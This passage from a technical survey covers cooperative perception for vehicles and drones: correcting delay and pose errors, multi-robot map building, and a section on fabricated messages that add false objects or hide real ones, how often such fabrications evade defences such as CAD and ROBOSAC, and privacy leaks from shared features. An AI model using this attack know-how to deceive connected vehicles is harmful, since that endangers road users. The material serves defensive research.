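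V2X-ViT also adds an encoding of the delay to the features, so the network can learn to compensate for moving objects. This raised AP@0.7 by only 1.1 to 2.0 points for delays of 100 to 400 milliseconds. To handle pose errors, it applies attention between neighbouring cells in windows of 4, 8 and 16 cells. The larger windows help it match features that the errors have moved further apart.

Raw points are harder to correct for delay because a single point doesn't record speed. The receiver first has to group points into objects and track them, as AutoCast does when it loses a message. Points on walls and parked cars need no such correction.

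### Using shared objects to correct a pose

If two machines detect the same parked car in different places, at least one of them has made an error. CoAlign, the method presented in *Robust Collaborative 3D Object Detection in Presence of Pose Errors* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2022), uses such disagreements to correct the machines' estimated poses (their positions and orientations). Each machine sends its estimated pose, its feature map and its bounding boxes, along with an uncertainty estimate for each box.

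The receiver places all the boxes on one map using the uncorrected poses, and treats boxes that lie close together as the same object. It then builds a graph whose nodes are machines and objects, with a link wherever a machine detected an object. For machine j and object k, the disagreement is:

eⱼₖ = zⱼₖ⁻¹ ∘ (ξⱼ⁻¹ ∘ χₖ)

Here ξⱼ is the machine's pose, χₖ is the object's pose, and zⱼₖ is the object's pose as that machine measured it. The symbol ∘ means applying one shift and rotation after another. The part in brackets is where the machine should have detected the object if both poses were right, so e is zero when everything agrees. The receiver adjusts the poses to minimise:

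E = Σ eⱼₖᵀ Ωⱼₖ eⱼₖ, where Ωⱼₖ = diag(1/σx², 1/σy², 1/σθ²)

The variances σ² come from the detector, so uncertain boxes count for less. The receiver keeps its own pose fixed, because only the relative poses matter for merging. It then warps the other machines' feature maps using the corrected poses.

Two objects at different distances are enough to distinguish an error in the sender's position from an error in its heading. Suppose the sender's boxes are 0.35 metres too far left at a distance of 20 metres and 1.05 metres too far left at 60 metres. A position error would shift both boxes equally. Here the shift grows by 0.7 metres over 40 metres, which corresponds to an angle of 1 degree, so rotating the sender's data by 1 degree corrects both boxes.

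CoAlign reduced the median relative pose error by 75 percent in Lu and colleagues' tests. It doesn't need exact poses for training, and its pose correction has no trained parameters, so the correction isn't tuned to one size of error.

However, this alignment works only if the machines have detected some of the same objects. Two cars on opposite sides of a large building may benefit most from sharing data but have no detections in common to align. A row of similar parked cars can also cause false matches. If the cars are 6 metres apart and the error exceeds 3 metres, each box lies closest to the wrong car.

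Late messages cause another problem, since CoAlign can only move a sender's data as a whole. If the only objects that both sender and receiver detect are cars travelling together at 15 metres per second, a 100-millisecond delay can look like a position error of 1.5 metres. Correcting that error would put the moving cars in the right place but shift any parked cars in the sender's data by 1.5 metres.

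### Both errors at once

Yang and colleagues compared corrections for each kind of error on DAIR-V2X. They used a delay of 200 milliseconds, pose errors with standard deviations of 0.5 metres and 3 degrees, and a combined test that also removed a random share of the features, up to 90 percent. These are the AP@0.7 scores in percent:

| Method | What it corrects | No errors | Delay | Pose errors | All combined |
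|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | – | 30.8 | 30.8 | 30.8 | 30.8 |
| Where2comm | neither | 52.2 | 41.4 | 31.5 | 27.8 |
| CoBEVFlow | delay | 51.6 | 42.4 | 31.2 | 27.2 |
| CoAlign | pose | 53.1 | 39.8 | 43.7 | 29.7 |
| Sparse2comm | both, and missing data | 53.8 | 47.9 | 45.4 | 39.5 |

CoAlign beat Where2comm by 12 points with pose errors but did slightly worse than it with delay. Pose correction therefore probably doesn't explain CoAlign's good results with delayed drone data, especially since Where2comm lost even less there. CoBEVFlow, which estimates motion in feature maps, beat Where2comm by only one point with delay. In the combined test, CoAlign and CoBEVFlow both scored lower than perception without sharing.

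Sparse2comm corrects the delay before the pose, because both errors appear as shifts in the map. It then estimates the small offset that remains in each cell, using training on feature maps that the researchers deliberately misplaced. Training Where2comm on misplaced maps raised its combined score only to 30.0 percent, so this kind of training does not explain most of the difference.

Filling in missing features helped more than either correction. Added alone to the baseline, it raised the combined score to 36.5 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for pose correction and 29.9 percent for delay correction. The test's 3-degree heading error is also severe. It is 15 times the error in the mmCooper tests and shifts the estimated position of an object 60 metres away by about 3.1 metres.

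The corrections suit the three kinds of message differently:

| Message | Correcting delay | Correcting pose |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Group points into objects, then move each object | Match walls, ground and other fixed surfaces |
| Features | Estimate a velocity for each cell | Match boxes sent alongside, or estimate an offset for each cell |
| Outputs | Move each box using its reported speed | Match boxes that both machines detected |

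Boxes are the easiest to correct for delay, because the receiver can shift each one separately with very little computing. Raw data gives the most information for correcting a pose, because fixed surfaces show height and tilt as well as position and heading.

### Why drones are harder to align

CoAlign corrects only two position coordinates and the heading, because its detector doesn't estimate the roll or pitch of bounding boxes. This is usually enough for cars on a fairly flat road, but not for a drone that tilts.

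If a drone is 50 metres up and its measured pitch is wrong by 1 degree, a point on the ground 100 metres ahead will be misplaced by about 0.9 metres horizontally and 1.7 metres vertically. The road surface there may appear as high as a car's roof, and shifting or rotating the map horizontally cannot correct its height. Raising or lowering the whole point cloud would not fix it either, because the vertical error is smaller nearer the drone.

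Timing errors make this worse. In V2U4Real, the drone's tilt changed by up to 10 degrees between sweeps, or 1 degree every 10 milliseconds if it turned steadily. A pose recorded 10 milliseconds too early could therefore cause the whole error in this example. The car's tilt mostly changed by no more than 2 degrees between sweeps, so the same timing error would usually cause an error of at most about 0.2 degrees.

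Li and colleagues refined the alignment by hand, but some boxes in their tests were still misplaced. They attribute this mainly to position errors caused by the different ways the car and drone move. A deployed drone would have to refine its alignment automatically or measure its tilt with very precise timing.

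## Can a receiver check what it is sent, and what does sending reveal?

A receiver can catch many false messages about places that it or another honest machine can also see. Sharing helps most where only the sender has a view, but there the receiver has almost nothing to check the message against. The messages also carry information about people in the street, who have usually not agreed to share it.

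### Errors, faults and lies

Some wrong messages are accidental. In *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks*, Zhang and colleagues note that tunnels and tall buildings block or reflect satellite signals, which makes positions less reliable. Faulty sensors also cause errors, such as a LiDAR knocked slightly out of alignment. Someone who controls a vehicle can also send false data on purpose.

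A constant fault produces the same offset in every message, so the pose corrections described earlier can often remove it. But a dishonest sender can choose which object to falsify, where and when, and keep the rest of the message accurate so that it passes inspection.

The sender computes a digital signature from the message with a secret key, and the receiver verifies it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the message came from the holder of the secret key and hasn't been altered since it was signed, but not whether the data was already false. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* that someone who controls a car can falsify the data before the car's software signs it. Secure hardware around the perception software could make that harder, but they consider it difficult to deploy and open to other attacks.

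### What a receiver can test

A receiver can check whether raw points are geometrically plausible. A laser beam normally stops at the first solid surface, so a point cloud with many points behind a car's bodywork is suspicious. The receiver can also compare the points with its own. Zhang and colleagues tried an existing geometric check, CARLO, on fabricated point clouds. It detected 77.7 percent of them with 3.9 percent false alarms. When the fabricated points fully obeyed the physics of a scanner, the check did little better than guessing, and over 70 percent of the fabrications still fooled the object detector.

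A bounding box comes without the sensor data used to produce it, but the receiver can still check it against other observations. If the receiver's laser beams passed through the spot and hit the road behind it, no car was there. Another sender with a clear view of the spot can also report that it is empty.

Features are the hardest to inspect. *CP-uniGuard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes feature maps as "not visually interpretable by humans", so moderate changes can go unnoticed. A receiver can tell roughly which patch of ground each cell describes, but it has no simple rule for what the numbers should be. Most defences therefore run the features through the detector and check the resulting boxes, or measure how far one sender's features differ from the others'.

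### Fabricated objects and a shared map of empty road

Zhang and colleagues measured how well fabricated data works against each kind of sharing. They used 600 simulated scenarios based on OPV2V, 300 for adding a false object and 300 for hiding a real one. Each had three to five connected cars, one of them hostile, and a target within 30 metres of the victim. The last two columns show how often their own defence detected the fabrication.

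| What cars share | False object added | Real object hidden | Addition detected | Hiding detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 86.0% | 87.3% | 83.8% | 81.2% |
| Features | 90.0% | 99.3% | 83.4% | 83.6% |
| Boxes | 98.7% | 0.3% | 80.8% | – |

When cars share detected boxes, a hostile car can trivially add a false object but finds it nearly impossible to hide a real one, because the receiver keeps any object that an honest car reports. When cars share raw data or features, the receiver combines the hostile car's data with everyone else's in the same calculation, so the hostile data can cancel good evidence. The test for added objects was lenient because it counted any overlap between a detected box and the target area as a success.

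The team also recorded eight scenarios with three real cars at Mcity, a test track in Michigan, and replayed them with driving software from Baidu. In one, the software stopped a turning car for a vehicle that did not exist. In another, it failed to yield to a real vehicle, and the replay ended in a collision.

Their defence, Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD), adds a second message. Each car divides the road around it into free, occupied and unknown areas and broadcasts this map. The receiver moves all the maps to a common time, merges them and trusts its own map where they conflict. It then compares the merged map with the objects it has detected:

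- suspected false object = detected box ∩ free area
- suspected hidden object = occupied area − detected boxes

The check raises an alarm if the suspicious area exceeds a threshold. In the Mcity scenarios, alarms came at least 1.5 seconds before the collision or hard braking, and the whole check took 92 milliseconds. Each map is about 10 KB, so sending ten a second would take 0.8 Mbps, half the capacity of a 1.6 Mbps radio link.

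The paper's abstract gives a detection rate of 91.5 percent, but its results table shows only the 81 to 84 percent above. CAD also does worse with small objects, because a slight error in a map can cover a whole person. Its false alarm rate was about 14 percent for pedestrians and 2 to 6 percent for vehicles.

Unintentional timing errors make false data harder to detect. In a test that delayed half the sweeps by 100 milliseconds, CAD found only 35 percent of false objects and 15 percent of missing objects when the maps were not aligned to a common time. Aligning them raised these rates to 60 and 40 percent.

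Much of CAD's success comes from the receiver's own view. Using only its own map, the receiver found 70 to 78 percent of false objects, including ordinary detector errors, and adding the other cars' maps raised this to 80 to 85 percent. Honest cars' maps together covered 95.6 percent of the area within 30 metres of the receiver, so the tests included few places that only the hostile car could see.

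### Looking for agreement

Another approach is to look for a group of senders whose data fits the receiver's own perception. Li, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Among Us*, do this with a method called ROBOSAC:

1. The receiver detects objects with its own data alone.
2. It picks a few teammates at random, merges their features with its own and detects again.
3. If the two results are similar enough, it keeps the joint result. Otherwise it draws another group, and after a set number of failures it uses only its own data.

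If a share h of the teammates is hostile, the chance that at least one of N groups of s teammates contains no hostile member is:

p = 1 − [1 − (1 − h)ˢ]ᴺ

With five teammates, one of them hostile, the formula gives a 99 percent chance that at least one of seven randomly drawn groups of three excludes the hostile teammate. This is slightly too high, because the formula treats the members of a group as independent. Only 4 of the 10 possible groups exclude the hostile teammate, so the true chance is 1 − 0.6⁷, or 97 percent.

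Li and colleagues tested this on one simulated scene with six vehicles. Average precision (AP@0.5) was 63.5 percent for the receiver alone, 39.7 percent with one hostile teammate and no defence, and 77.3 percent with ROBOSAC and up to seven draws. Each joint detection took 27 milliseconds, so a car that sweeps ten times a second has time for about three draws. Three draws were enough to find a group with no hostile teammate in 77 percent of frames.

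The formula needs the share of hostile teammates, which ROBOSAC can estimate by trying large groups first. CP-uniGuard, from Hu and colleagues, does not need that share and adjusts its agreement threshold as conditions change.

Both methods use the receiver's own perception as the reference. Yu, Wu and colleagues argue in *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) that an attacker could interfere with the receiver's sensors too, so they compare each result with the previous frame. They divide the number of matching boxes by the number of distinct boxes in the two frames. This ratio averaged about 0.8 without an attack and rarely exceeded 0.3 under attack.

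In each frame, the method splits the vehicles into two groups and checks each group's joint result. A vehicle becomes a suspect if no group containing it ever passes. With five vehicles, the method averaged 2.5 checks per frame, compared with 7.1 for ROBOSAC, and identified every hostile vehicle even when four of the five were hostile. But it took about 100 frames to settle with 15 vehicles and up to 500 with 20. At ten frames a second, 500 frames is 50 seconds, longer than many cars stay within radio range of each other. The method also assumes that the first frame is correct.

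These tests used attacks that corrupted much of the scene. If ten objects stay the same and a hostile sender adds one false pedestrian, the similarity between frames is 10/11 = 0.91, which looks normal. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ROBOSAC also relies on false data having a large effect on the output. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) found that existing defences caught fewer than 13 percent of small falsified shifts in objects' positions, while their own object-by-object check caught 58 to 84 percent with 5 percent false alarms.

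Other recent defences estimate how much to trust each sender. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) describes a system that learns how well pairs of agents' observations agree and gives less weight to suspicious ones. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to estimate how trustworthy each agent and each tracked object is.

As a simplified example, suppose that 99 percent of senders are honest, and that clear observations contradict 5 percent of honest senders' reports and 50 percent of hostile senders' reports. After three contradictions in a row, the probability that a sender is honest falls from 99 to 9 percent. However, a hostile sender can earn trust by reporting accurately where others can check, then lie about a place others cannot see.

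### When there is only one witness

Suppose a car reports a child behind a truck, in a spot that neither the receiver nor two other cars can see. If the receiver counts the other cars' silence as votes against the report, it will reject a true warning by two votes to one. If it treats them as abstaining, it will accept a false report from a single lying car. A majority of honest cars doesn't help when none of them can see the spot.

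CAD has the same limit. Zhang and colleagues state that it can work only if at least one honest vehicle observes the disputed place. They add that majority voting is of limited use in identifying the attacker when honest connected cars don't dominate the road. Agreement among cars can also mislead if several are repeating one original report, which is the double-counting problem described earlier.

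The receiver can still adjust for the possibility of a lie. In the earlier pedestrian example, one honest report raised the probability of a pedestrian from 5 to 38 percent. If some senders are hostile and always report a pedestrian, a report raises the probability only to 34 percent when 1 percent of senders are hostile, and to 18 percent when 10 percent are.

How a receiver should act on an unverified report depends on the harm a mistake could do. Slowing gently for a child who isn't there delays the vehicle slightly, while ignoring a real child could be fatal. Relying on a single unverified report that a hidden road is empty is much riskier. A cautious receiver could therefore let unverified reports reduce its speed but never raise it. Hostile senders could still cause needless stops, and hard braking risks a collision from behind.

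### Messages in plain language

Some experimental cars exchange sentences instead of boxes or features. A message might describe a cyclist, the sender's plan and the reason for that plan. People can read such messages easily, but comparing them with measurements is harder to do in software. For example, if the sender reports "a vehicle approaching from the left", that vehicle is on the right of a car facing the other way.

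*SafeCoop* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) handles this by extracting each object's distance and angle from the text, converting them to the receiver's viewpoint and writing a new sentence. Three software agents, each based on a multimodal language model, then inspect the message. One looks for harmful content, another compares the text with the receiver's camera images, and the third compares it with other cars' messages and the sender's earlier ones. The system averages their scores and discards messages that look too suspicious.

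The test used 32 CARLA scenarios with four connected cars. As before, the driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for incidents.

| Messages | Driving score | Route completed | Driving score with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 55.9 | 72.1% | – |
| None | 34.7 | 55.7% | – |
| Partly or wholly lost | 39.6 | 58.0% | – |
| Delayed or repeated | 42.3 | 58.1% | 46.3 |
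| False content | 30.3 | 42.6% | 51.3 |
| False content from forged identities too | 35.1 | 49.3% | 52.6 |

Cars that received false content scored lower than cars that received no messages, and the defence recovered most of the loss. Despite the lower score, cars that received false content had about half as many collisions with other vehicles (0.55 compared with 1.04), partly because they covered less of their routes.

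Old messages were much harder to recognise than false ones. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 62 percent for false content but 33 percent for delayed or repeated messages, whose content had once been true. For false content from forged identities, F1 varied by language model, from 7 percent with GPT-4.1-nano to 75 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The checks took between 0.7 and 3.1 seconds, depending on the model, and a car at 40 mph covers 13 to 55 metres in that time. The simulator paused until every model had finished, so the driving scores don't include this delay. Newer models may be faster and more accurate, but the results don't show that the defence would work in moving traffic.

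### What the messages reveal about people

Camera images expose the most, since they can show faces, licence plates and anything else in view. A sender can blur these details before transmitting, but then the receiver can't use them. Cooper's proposal to request only the part of an image that contains a licence plate would reduce the data sent but still identify the car. LiDAR points show a person's position and rough shape, but usually not in enough detail to recognise a face.

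Object lists reveal locations even though they contain no pictures. Each message gives the sender's own position, so a series of messages can reveal where a driver lives and works. Each message also gives the positions of pedestrians and cyclists who carry no radio and can't opt out.

Vehicle radio systems can change a car's identifier from time to time to make tracking harder. But a car moves so little between messages that an observer can easily link the old identifier to the new one if the nearest other car is 10 metres away. Changing identifiers also makes it harder for receivers to build a record of which senders are trustworthy.

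A neural network can recover part of the original scene from feature maps, even though the maps look meaningless to a person. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Concealing Cooperative Perception for BEV Scene Segmentation*, trained a network to rebuild camera images from shared bird's-eye-view features. The rebuilt images showed details such as vehicle type and colour. An attacker needs matching pairs of images and features to train such a network, and anyone with the same encoder can make these with their own camera.

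To prevent this, the team added a small hiding network that alters the features before transmission. They trained it against the reconstruction network, while training the perception network to use the altered features. Accuracy in mapping the scene hardly changed, with IoU falling from 57.29 to 57.28 percent.

The privacy gain is much less clear. Structural similarity between the rebuilt and original images (1 means identical) fell only from 0.352 to 0.347. The signal-to-noise ratio fell from 13.4 to 12.9 decibels, which means the typical pixel error rose from about 21 to 23 percent of the full brightness range. A measure of how unrealistic the images look rose more, from 281 to 378.

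Wang and colleagues call this strong concealment, but an image can look less realistic and still reveal a car's colour. A more direct test would measure how often people or software can still identify a vehicle. The experiment used simulated images and did not test faces or number plates. An attacker could also train a new reconstruction network on the altered features.

Other systems use "privacy" to mean protecting manufacturers' proprietary information. Maleki and Radha describe Faster-HEAL as privacy-preserving because manufacturers can keep their model weights and sensor settings to themselves, and in *PEARL* they explicitly define privacy this way. Both systems still send features from one car to another, using adapters to make them readable to the receiver, so they also share whatever those features reveal about people nearby.

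## How do several robots build one map?

A team of robots builds one map by finding places that several of them have visited and joining their separate maps there. Robots often build maps in mines, tunnels and buildings, where they have no satellite positioning and must work out their own positions from the map they are still making. Engineers call this simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM). A car can discard another car's laser sweep a tenth of a second after using it to detect a pedestrian, but a map keeps what the robots have measured, so it grows as they move, and an early position error stays in it.

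### How position errors build up

Each robot usually begins with its own coordinate system, whose origin is its starting point. It then tracks its position by adding up many small estimated movements, a method called odometry. A robot with a LiDAR, for example, can align each sweep with the one before to measure how far it has moved and turned.

Every step adds a small error, and errors in heading matter most. If a robot misjudges one turn by 1 degree, its estimated position is 1.75 metres too far to one side after 100 metres and 17.5 metres after a kilometre, and everything it maps along the way is displaced too.

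In *Multi-Robot Decentralized Collaborative SLAM in Planetary Analogue Environments*, Lajoie, Soma and colleagues (2026) drove three robots around a mock Martian landscape at the Canadian Space Agency. With odometry alone, the robots' average position errors were 2.5, 4.3 and 3.6 metres. The most accurate robot had wheels and suspension, while the other two ran on tracks and vibrated much more, which probably made their sweeps harder to align.

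A robot can measure its accumulated error when it recognises a place it has already mapped. This recognition is called a loop closure. A loop closure between two robots also shows how their coordinate systems align.

### Finding the same place in two maps

A team of robots records too much data to compare all of it. In *Swarm-SLAM*, Lajoie and Beltrame (2023) tested three robots that travelled a total of 475 metres around an indoor car park and stored 3,103 keyframes, which are sensor snapshots with an estimated pose. If each robot stored a third of them, there were about 3.2 million possible pairs of keyframes from different robots. The robots found 67 loop closures between them.

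Most systems narrow the search in steps:

1. Each robot estimates its own motion and stores a keyframe every metre or two.
2. It computes a descriptor for each keyframe, a short list of numbers that summarises the place, and sends it to the other robots.
3. A robot that receives a descriptor compares it with its own. If two are similar enough, it requests more detail, such as a point cloud or a set of distinctive image points with their 3D positions.
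4. It aligns the two sets of detailed data to measure the relative pose, and drops the match if too few points agree.
5. It compares the remaining matches with each other and rejects those that contradict the rest.
6. A solver adjusts all the robots' poses together, and each robot moves the pieces of its map to fit its corrected poses.

The last step lets robots correct their maps without sending them. In *Kimera-Multi* (Chang, Tian and colleagues, 2020), each robot builds a 3D surface with labels such as "road" or "building", then bends that surface to fit its corrected path.

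Drones can send much less data by sharing only the descriptors from a keyframe. *D²SLAM* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists 1.2 KB for a compact stereo keyframe, which contains only descriptors, and 20.1 KB for a complete one. At five keyframes a second, that is 0.05 Mbps compared with 0.8 Mbps. Once the drones have a common coordinate system, they broadcast complete keyframes only when they are within about 3 to 5 metres of each other, because they then need very accurate relative positions to avoid collisions.

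A good descriptor stays the same when a robot returns from another direction. Scan Context, which Swarm-SLAM uses for LiDAR, divides the area around the scanner into rings and sectors and stores the greatest height in each cell in a table. If the robot turns on the spot, the table's columns shift but their values stay the same. If it returns a few metres to one side, objects fall into different cells and the values change.

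*OrthoMark* (Li, 2026) uses a Fourier transform to break a top-down view of the scan into waves. Its 1.9 KB descriptor keeps the strength of each wave but not its position, so a sideways move has little effect.

Li leaves height out of the descriptor because the heights a scanner can measure on an object depend on how far away it is. One scanner in the tests, mounted 0.9 metres above the ground, measures nothing higher than about 2.2 metres on a tree 5 metres away, but can reach the upper branches from a greater distance. Height becomes useful once the receiver has aligned two scans. For each half-metre square of ground, OrthoMark sends 16 bits that record which heights contained laser returns. This takes 1.6 to 5.3 KB per keyframe, compared with 38 to 69 KB for a point cloud. When two robots passed the same place in opposite directions, the agreement score for their heights was 0.47 with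 the correct alignment and 0.09 with one that faced the wrong way.

### Choosing which matches to check

The requests for detail account for most of the data sent. In the Mars test, the radio links carried about 5 to 20 Mbps when connected but usually failed once the robots were about 40 metres apart. Lajoie and colleagues recorded the links' capacity during the drive and later measured how much data Swarm-SLAM would have sent without a limit. The links had enough capacity at first, but as the maps grew and overlapped more, the number of likely matches rose until the system would have needed to send more data than the links could carry.

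A stricter similarity threshold reduces the number of requests but also loses correct matches. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.85 removed many false matches and many correct ones. A strict setting suits robots that cover the same ground repeatedly, but robots whose paths rarely cross may need every match they can find.

Swarm-SLAM can also limit how many matches it checks and choose the most useful ones. Suppose two robots drive down a long tunnel and have 50 possible matches at the entrance and two at the far end. The entrance matches may look the most similar, but after the first few they add little. A match at the far end would correct the drift both robots have accumulated.

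Lajoie and Beltrame find such matches by treating poses as points in a network and measurements as links between them. They choose the matches that most increase the network's algebraic connectivity, which is low when cutting a few weak links would split the network in two. In their tests, this reduced position error with fewer matches than checking the most similar pairs first did.

### Solving for every pose at once

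The result of all this matching is a pose graph. Its nodes are the robots' poses at different times, and its links are measured relative poses from odometry and loop closures. The measurements never agree exactly, so the solver looks for the poses that fit them best. In slightly simplified form, Xu and colleagues minimise:

E = Σ ( ‖pⱼ − pᵢ − Rᵢ dᵢⱼ‖² / σd² + ‖Rⱼ − Rᵢ Qᵢⱼ‖² / σr² )

The sum covers every link from a pose i to a pose j. Here p is a position, R is a rotation matrix, dᵢⱼ is the measured displacement as seen from pose i, and Qᵢⱼ is the measured rotation. As before, σd² and σr² are variances, so precise measurements get more weight. Each measurement appears only once, which avoids the double counting described earlier.

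A one-dimensional example shows how the solver spreads out a disagreement. Robots A and B leave the same starting point along a straight corridor. A's odometry puts it at 10 metres and B's puts it at 12. They then meet, and A measures B as 1 metre ahead. This measurement has twice the weight of each odometry estimate, so the solver minimises:

E = (a − 10)² + (b − 12)² + 2(b − a − 1)²

Setting both derivatives to zero gives:

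3a − 2b = 8
3b − 2a = 14

The solution is a = 10.4 and b = 11.6. Each robot's estimated position moves 0.4 metres, so the gap between the two shrinks from 2 metres to 1.2. It doesn't shrink to 1 metre because E also includes the odometry. E falls from 2 to 0.4.

Real pose graphs are harder to solve because rotations make the equations nonlinear, and a solver can end at a poor solution if its initial headings are inaccurate. For one set of recordings, Xu and colleagues found that estimating the rotations first reduced the final value of E from 1,920 to 61. They skipped this step in actual flights because the drones' heading estimates were already accurate.

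### How one false match bends the map

Least squares works badly when a measurement is completely wrong. Suppose robot B waits at the start of a corridor while robot A drives 100 metres along it in ten measured steps of 10 metres. The two ends of the corridor look alike, so a false match places A next to B. If all eleven measurements have equal weight, a map that keeps the corridor at its true length has one error of 100 metres, so E is 100² = 10,000.

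The solver can get a much lower total by spreading the error. If it shrinks every step to 0.91 metres, the corridor becomes 9.1 metres long and each of the eleven measurements is wrong by 9.1 metres. E is then only about 909, so the solver returns a map in which the corridor has lost nine-tenths of its length.

One remedy is to cap how much any single measurement can add to E:

cost = min(error² / σ², c²)

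With a variance of 1 and a cap of 9, ignoring the false match adds a penalty of only 9, and the corridor keeps its length. Capped penalties are harder to minimise, so Swarm-SLAM uses graduated non-convexity (GNC), which starts with an easier version of the problem and gradually makes it stricter. Chang, Ebadi and colleagues (2022), in *LAMP 2.0*, found that GNC still worked when more than 80 percent of the detected loop closures were false. In Swarm-SLAM's car park experiment, where many sections looked alike, GNC rejected 10 of the 67 loop closures.

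GNC can still fail when false matches are consistent with each other. Li ran Swarm-SLAM on recordings from three robots in a symmetrical square, where one side looks like the opposite side turned by 180 degrees. The system mismatched neighbouring keyframes in the same way, so the false matches were consistent.

| Method | Loop closures between robots | Position error of the joint map | Data sent |
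|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm-SLAM's original matching | 0 | no joint map | – |
| OrthoMark, detail on request | 12 | 6.9 m | 8.5 MB |
| OrthoMark, broadcast to all | 1,238 | 127.5 m | 16.0 MB |
| Broadcast, with a consistency check | 980 | 2.0 m | 21.2 MB |

The version with 1,238 loop closures produced a far worse map than the version with 12, because about 11 percent of its matches were false. The consistency check fixed this by working out what each match implies about the two robots' coordinate systems:

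T = P Z Q⁻¹

Each match between two robots measures the second robot's pose relative to the first (Z). Combining Z with each robot's pose in its own coordinates (P and Q) gives T, which converts the second robot's coordinates to the first's. Every correct match between the same two robots should therefore give roughly the same T. The system accepts a match only if its T is within 10 metres and 10 degrees of the alignment that the most matches support, and at least three matches must support that alignment.

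The tolerance has to be wide because drift changes T slightly over time. The check also assumes that correct matches outnumber any one group of consistent false ones. If the robots mostly mistook one side of a symmetrical place for the other, the check could keep the false matches and reject the correct ones.

### One server or many solvers

A team can send its measurements to a central computer or solve the pose graph on the robots. Engineers often mix up the terms "decentralised" and "distributed". Xu and colleagues call a system decentralised if it has no central computer and distributed if it divides the calculation among several machines. Swarm-SLAM, for example, is decentralised, but its final calculation isn't distributed because only one robot at a time does it.

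| System | Where the solver runs | What the robots send |
|---|---|---|
| LAMP 2.0 | Base station | Pose graphs and a point cloud about every 2 metres |
| Kimera-Multi | All connected robots | Image descriptors, image points for likely matches, and poses linked to other robots |
| Swarm-SLAM | One robot chosen at each meeting | Descriptors, image points or scans for likely matches, and pose graphs |
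| D²SLAM | All drones | Descriptors, complete keyframes when close, and intermediate results |

The corridor example also shows how robots can solve the problem without a server. A treats B's position as fixed and calculates its own best position, then B does the same with A's new position:

a = (10 + 2(b − 1)) / 3
b = (12 + 2(a + 1)) / 3

If b starts at 12, the first round gives a = 10.67 and b = 11.78, and the second gives a = 10.52 and b = 11.68. The positions approach a = 10.4 and b = 11.6, and neither robot sends its odometry. But every round needs another exchange of messages, and a large graph can need hundreds of rounds.

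*Resilient and Distributed Multi-Robot Visual SLAM* (Tian, Chang and colleagues, 2023) compared distributed and central designs using recordings from eight robots that had driven through buildings, streets and tunnels at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The robots exchanged data over a real wireless network. Kimera-Multi's distributed solver took a median of 698 rounds and an average of 174 seconds, while a central solver averaged 1.65 seconds. The central solver was also more accurate, with a position error of 5.8 metres compared with 7.7 metres.

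The distributed system found loop closures faster because the robots shared the work. In a test with eight robots in tunnels, the central computer still hadn't checked all possible matches after 3,500 seconds, about twice as long as the robots had driven. Groups of connected robots could also improve their maps while out of range of the base station. In a live test, two robots ran out of battery and another lost its camera, but the remaining five still produced reasonable paths.

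Swarm-SLAM avoids the long exchange by having the lowest-numbered robot in range solve the graph for the whole group. The group adopts the coordinate system of the lowest-numbered robot that any of its members has been linked to. If robots 0 and 2 meet, then robots 1, 2 and 3, and then robots 3 and 4, all five end up using robot 0's coordinate system without ever meeting as a group.

Lajoie and Beltrame compared using one solver with the distributed version of GNC, which divides the work, on a 10-kilometre recording split among five simulated robots. The single solver needed 485 KB of data and 197 seconds, and its error was 4.0 metres. The distributed version needed 4,485 KB and 71 seconds, and its error was 7.2 metres.

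*Overlapping Domain Decomposition for Distributed Pose Graph Optimization* (2026) describes a compromise in which each robot includes some of its neighbours' poses in its own calculation. The calculations therefore overlap, and corrections spread faster. The method needed about a third as many rounds as earlier distributed solvers, with an average of only 36 kilobits exchanged between robots per round.

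*riMESA* (2026) reduces the need for constant contact by having robots update their estimates through occasional exchanges in pairs. The method performed poorly with very noisy measurements when robots could measure only their distance from each other. A distance of 10 metres places a teammate somewhere on a circle, so it constrains the map much less than a full relative pose does.

### What field tests have achieved

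The table combines results from several systems. Distances are totals for the whole team, and each error is the typical gap between the robots' estimated and reference paths.

| Test | Team | Distance | Data | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMP 2.0, limestone mine | 4 robots | 6 km | – | 0.7–1.3 m |
| LAMP 2.0, DARPA course | 4 robots | 1.2 km | – | 0.15–0.21 m |
| Kimera-Multi, MIT campus | 8 robots | 7.8 km | 0.12 MB/s per pair | 7.7 m |
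| Swarm-SLAM, car park | 3 robots | 475 m | 95 MB in total | – |
| Swarm-SLAM, mock Mars | 3 robots | – | exceeded the links' capacity | 3.7 m |
| D²SLAM, two flights | 2 drones | about 100 m and 150 m | – | 0.09 m and 0.15 m |

The systems cannot be ranked by these errors, because the routes, sensors and starting conditions differed. LAMP 2.0 was built for the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US competition in underground exploration. Its robots used LiDAR and began by scanning three reflective plates at the entrance, so they shared a coordinate system from the start. Kimera-Multi recognised places with cameras, and on one route it found no matches where robots passed in opposite directions.

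Joining maps doesn't always make each robot's own path more accurate. On the DARPA course, loop closures between robots reduced one robot's error from 0.37 to 0.20 metres, but in the mine, another robot's error rose from 0.90 to 1.01 metres. In the Mars test, the joint map's error was 3.7 metres, slightly higher than the 3.5-metre average of the three odometry errors. That comparison is unfair to the joint map, because the researchers fitted each odometry path to the reference separately, while the joint map also had to place the robots correctly relative to each other.

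More loop closures don't always help either. On recordings from a college campus, OrthoMark found 835 loop closures between robots, compared with 153 for Swarm-SLAM's original method, and used 14.4 MB of data instead of 82.2 MB, but the position error stayed at about 3 metres. Li then replaced the loop closures with perfect measurements between the same places, and the error still didn't improve, because it came from the odometry between those places.

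Wireless conditions were poor in several tests. In the MIT tunnels, the network lost 46 percent of packets and delayed some messages by more than 7 seconds. Tian and colleagues found that requests for image points sometimes used most of the capacity and slowed the solver's messages. They suggest dividing the network's capacity among message types according to urgency.

### Maps made of Gaussians

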